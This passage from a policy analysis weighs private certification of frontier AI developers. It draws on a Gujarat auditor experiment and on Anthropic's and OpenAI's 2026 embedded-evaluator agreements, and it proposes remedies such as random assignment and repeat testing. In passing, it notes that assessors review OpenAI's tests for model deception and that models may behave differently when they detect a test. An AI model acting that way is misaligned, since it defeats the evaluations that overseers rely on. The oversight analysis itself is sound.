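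A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission the power to revoke a rating agency's official status, but none of the three dominant agencies lost that status over the financial crisis. In 2013 the commission barred Egan-Jones, a far smaller agency, from rating government and asset-backed securities under its official status for at least 18 months because the agency had misstated its experience. In 2015 Standard & Poor's, one of the three, accepted a one-year ban on rating one type of commercial mortgage security. The offenses differed, so the two cases are an imperfect comparison of how the commission treats large and small agencies. But they suggest that regulators of a concentrated industry prefer partial penalties, which Ball's outline doesn't include.

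### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pick and pay an inspector comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to new rules:

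- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The true figure was 59 percent, according to repeat measurements. The false readings clustered just below the limit, so auditors apparently wrote down numbers that would let plants pass.

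Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The difference remained when the economists compared readings by the same auditor under both systems, so it wasn't due to more honest auditors working in one group. Emissions from plants under the new rules also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a moderate improvement, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

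All four changes applied to the same plants, so the experiment can't show that random assignment would work without the repeat measurements or the central fund. It also didn't test Ball's threat, because a corrupt auditor's other clients lost nothing. No plant could decline the audit, and the regulator could punish plants that exceeded the limits, so they had a reason to react to honest readings.

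The most important difference from AI is that Gujarat's government had already made the first two decisions, setting the pollution limits and the ways to measure emissions. The experiment changed only who chose the auditors and how they were paid, and that was enough to turn mostly false reports into mostly honest ones. Ball's certifiers would have the same conflict of interest as the old auditors, and would also write the standard. A certifier could please a client without falsifying a result by adopting a standard that the client already met.

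### How developers arrange outside review today

No American law yet requires frontier developers to admit auditors, and the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028, so developers and evaluators negotiate the terms themselves. In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders access comparable to what employees have.

Anthropic gave this access to METR in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish its risk assessments. METR's six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

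METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers must trust its judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed. The report still worried researchers and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

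OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed conditions for its six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behavior such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any access beyond what the agreement grants. Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted version goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested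 and whether OpenAI agreed, and it states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the pilot's disclosure terms. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. However, if an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so the public could learn that information is missing without learning what it is.

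The delays are sometimes justified. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish their findings. That is normal practice for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that a new model isn't ready for release, a delay of a few weeks could keep the public from learning this until after the release.

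Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, but is glad that the company voluntarily invited credible assessors.

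None of these agreements gives a developer legal protection, so they aren't certification, but they indicate what developers ask for when they control the terms. Under Ball's scheme, a certifier could refuse to grant a certificate without full access, which would give it more bargaining power than METR or Transluce has now. But a developer that disliked the demand could apply to another certifier.

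Who pays for evaluation is even less settled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although the company thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's October update says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and Accenture doesn't clearly meet that condition.

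Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and facilities. But OpenAI chose Transluce, screened its staff and agreed on its scope, so a developer can keep a lot of control over an inspector without paying it.

### Remedies and their costs

A public risk standard, as in Hadfield and Clark's model, would deal most directly with lax certifiers, because the commission could refuse to license any certifier whose methods didn't meet the standard. This would give up the competition between levels of safety that Ball's design allows, but that seems a small loss because people outside the industry have more reason to fear this kind of competition than any other.

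Writing a standard precise enough to constrain certifiers is harder. Gujarat could express its limit on particulates as a number, but a rule that a model must not "significantly" help someone make a weapon leaves certifiers to decide what is significant, and a lax certifier would interpret the word in the developer's favor. To make the rule more precise, the commission would need some of the expertise that private certification was supposed to supply.

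Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for an easy certifier, and it could work even if certification stayed voluntary. In the example, the careless developer would still join if it drew Strict, because certification costs $165 million and the protection is worth $250 million to it. The law would have to prevent it from withdrawing and reapplying in order to draw Lax. A developer with few assets would probably decline certification, as it would under any serious standard.

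Assignment also has practical problems. Few organizations can do this work, and an expert in cybersecurity may be a poor judge of biological risks. A new certifier needs time to learn a company's systems, so frequent changes would waste effort. The authority could draw from a list of certifiers qualified for each kind of developer and keep each assignment for several years, but a specialist list might contain only one or two names. Assignment is politically difficult too. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new structured securities, but the final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

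Pooled fees suit random assignment. Every certified developer would pay into a fund, and the authority would pay the certifiers from it, so a certifier wouldn't lose income by failing a client. But in a voluntary scheme, a developer could leave and stop paying. If five developers paid equally, one departure would cut the fund's income by a fifth, so certifiers as a group would still have a reason to keep the largest contributors content. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers, like New York's, would avoid this problem, but it would charge companies for a scheme they had declined to join.

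The Gujarat system of repeat measurements would also need money. A second team would rerun some of the certifier's tests on the same model, and the authority could pay certifiers more for results that the second team reproduced. The federal testing center is the obvious candidate to do the reruns, but it is small and already has other work. A mismatch would be harder to interpret than one between two readings from a chimney, because models can give different answers on different runs and may behave differently when they detect a test.

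Ball suggests that certifiers' employees might have to sell their shares in AI companies, that recent industry employees could be barred from certifiers' boards, and that the law could cap the proportion of staff who had worked in the industry. Such rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a frontier company. The rules should also cover conflicts of interest between companies. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that hoped to sell itself to its client would have a reason to assess that client leniently.

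Published reports would let outsiders compare certifiers. If the public could see that Lax had passed every model it ever tested, customers and insurers might trust its certificates less, and a lax certifier would lose some of its appeal without any action by the commission. But METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a report can be public while its best evidence is not. Some information should also stay secret, such as a method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model. A statute could require certifiers to send the unredacted report to the licensing authority, which could then check whether the redactions were justified. Under the Transluce agreement, by contrast, the only outside check on OpenAI's redactions is a committee of the company's parent foundation.

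*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the groups behind September's letter to the Senate, goes furthest. Besides the public standards and compulsory audits demanded in the letter, ARI wants the government to approve any private inspectors and keep the power to restrict a dangerous model. Because no mature market of private inspectors exists, the government would do the inspections first and hand them over gradually. ARI would also rule out any safe harbor, which would remove the bargain at the center of Ball's scheme. The plan requires a capable public agency, which Congress has so far declined to fund, and would give it powers that a president could misuse.

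A narrower public power could make Ball's threat more credible. The commission could take over a failed certifier's clients for six months, inspect them itself or through a substitute, and let those that passed keep their protection. It would then be much more willing to revoke a license, because careful developers wouldn't suffer for their certifier's faults. But they would also have less reason to avoid Lax. The cautious developer in the example could save $30 million every year, confident that it would pass any emergency inspection. To keep some deterrent, the commission could charge each client of a failed certifier for the inspection and add a penalty larger than the total the client had saved by choosing that certifier.
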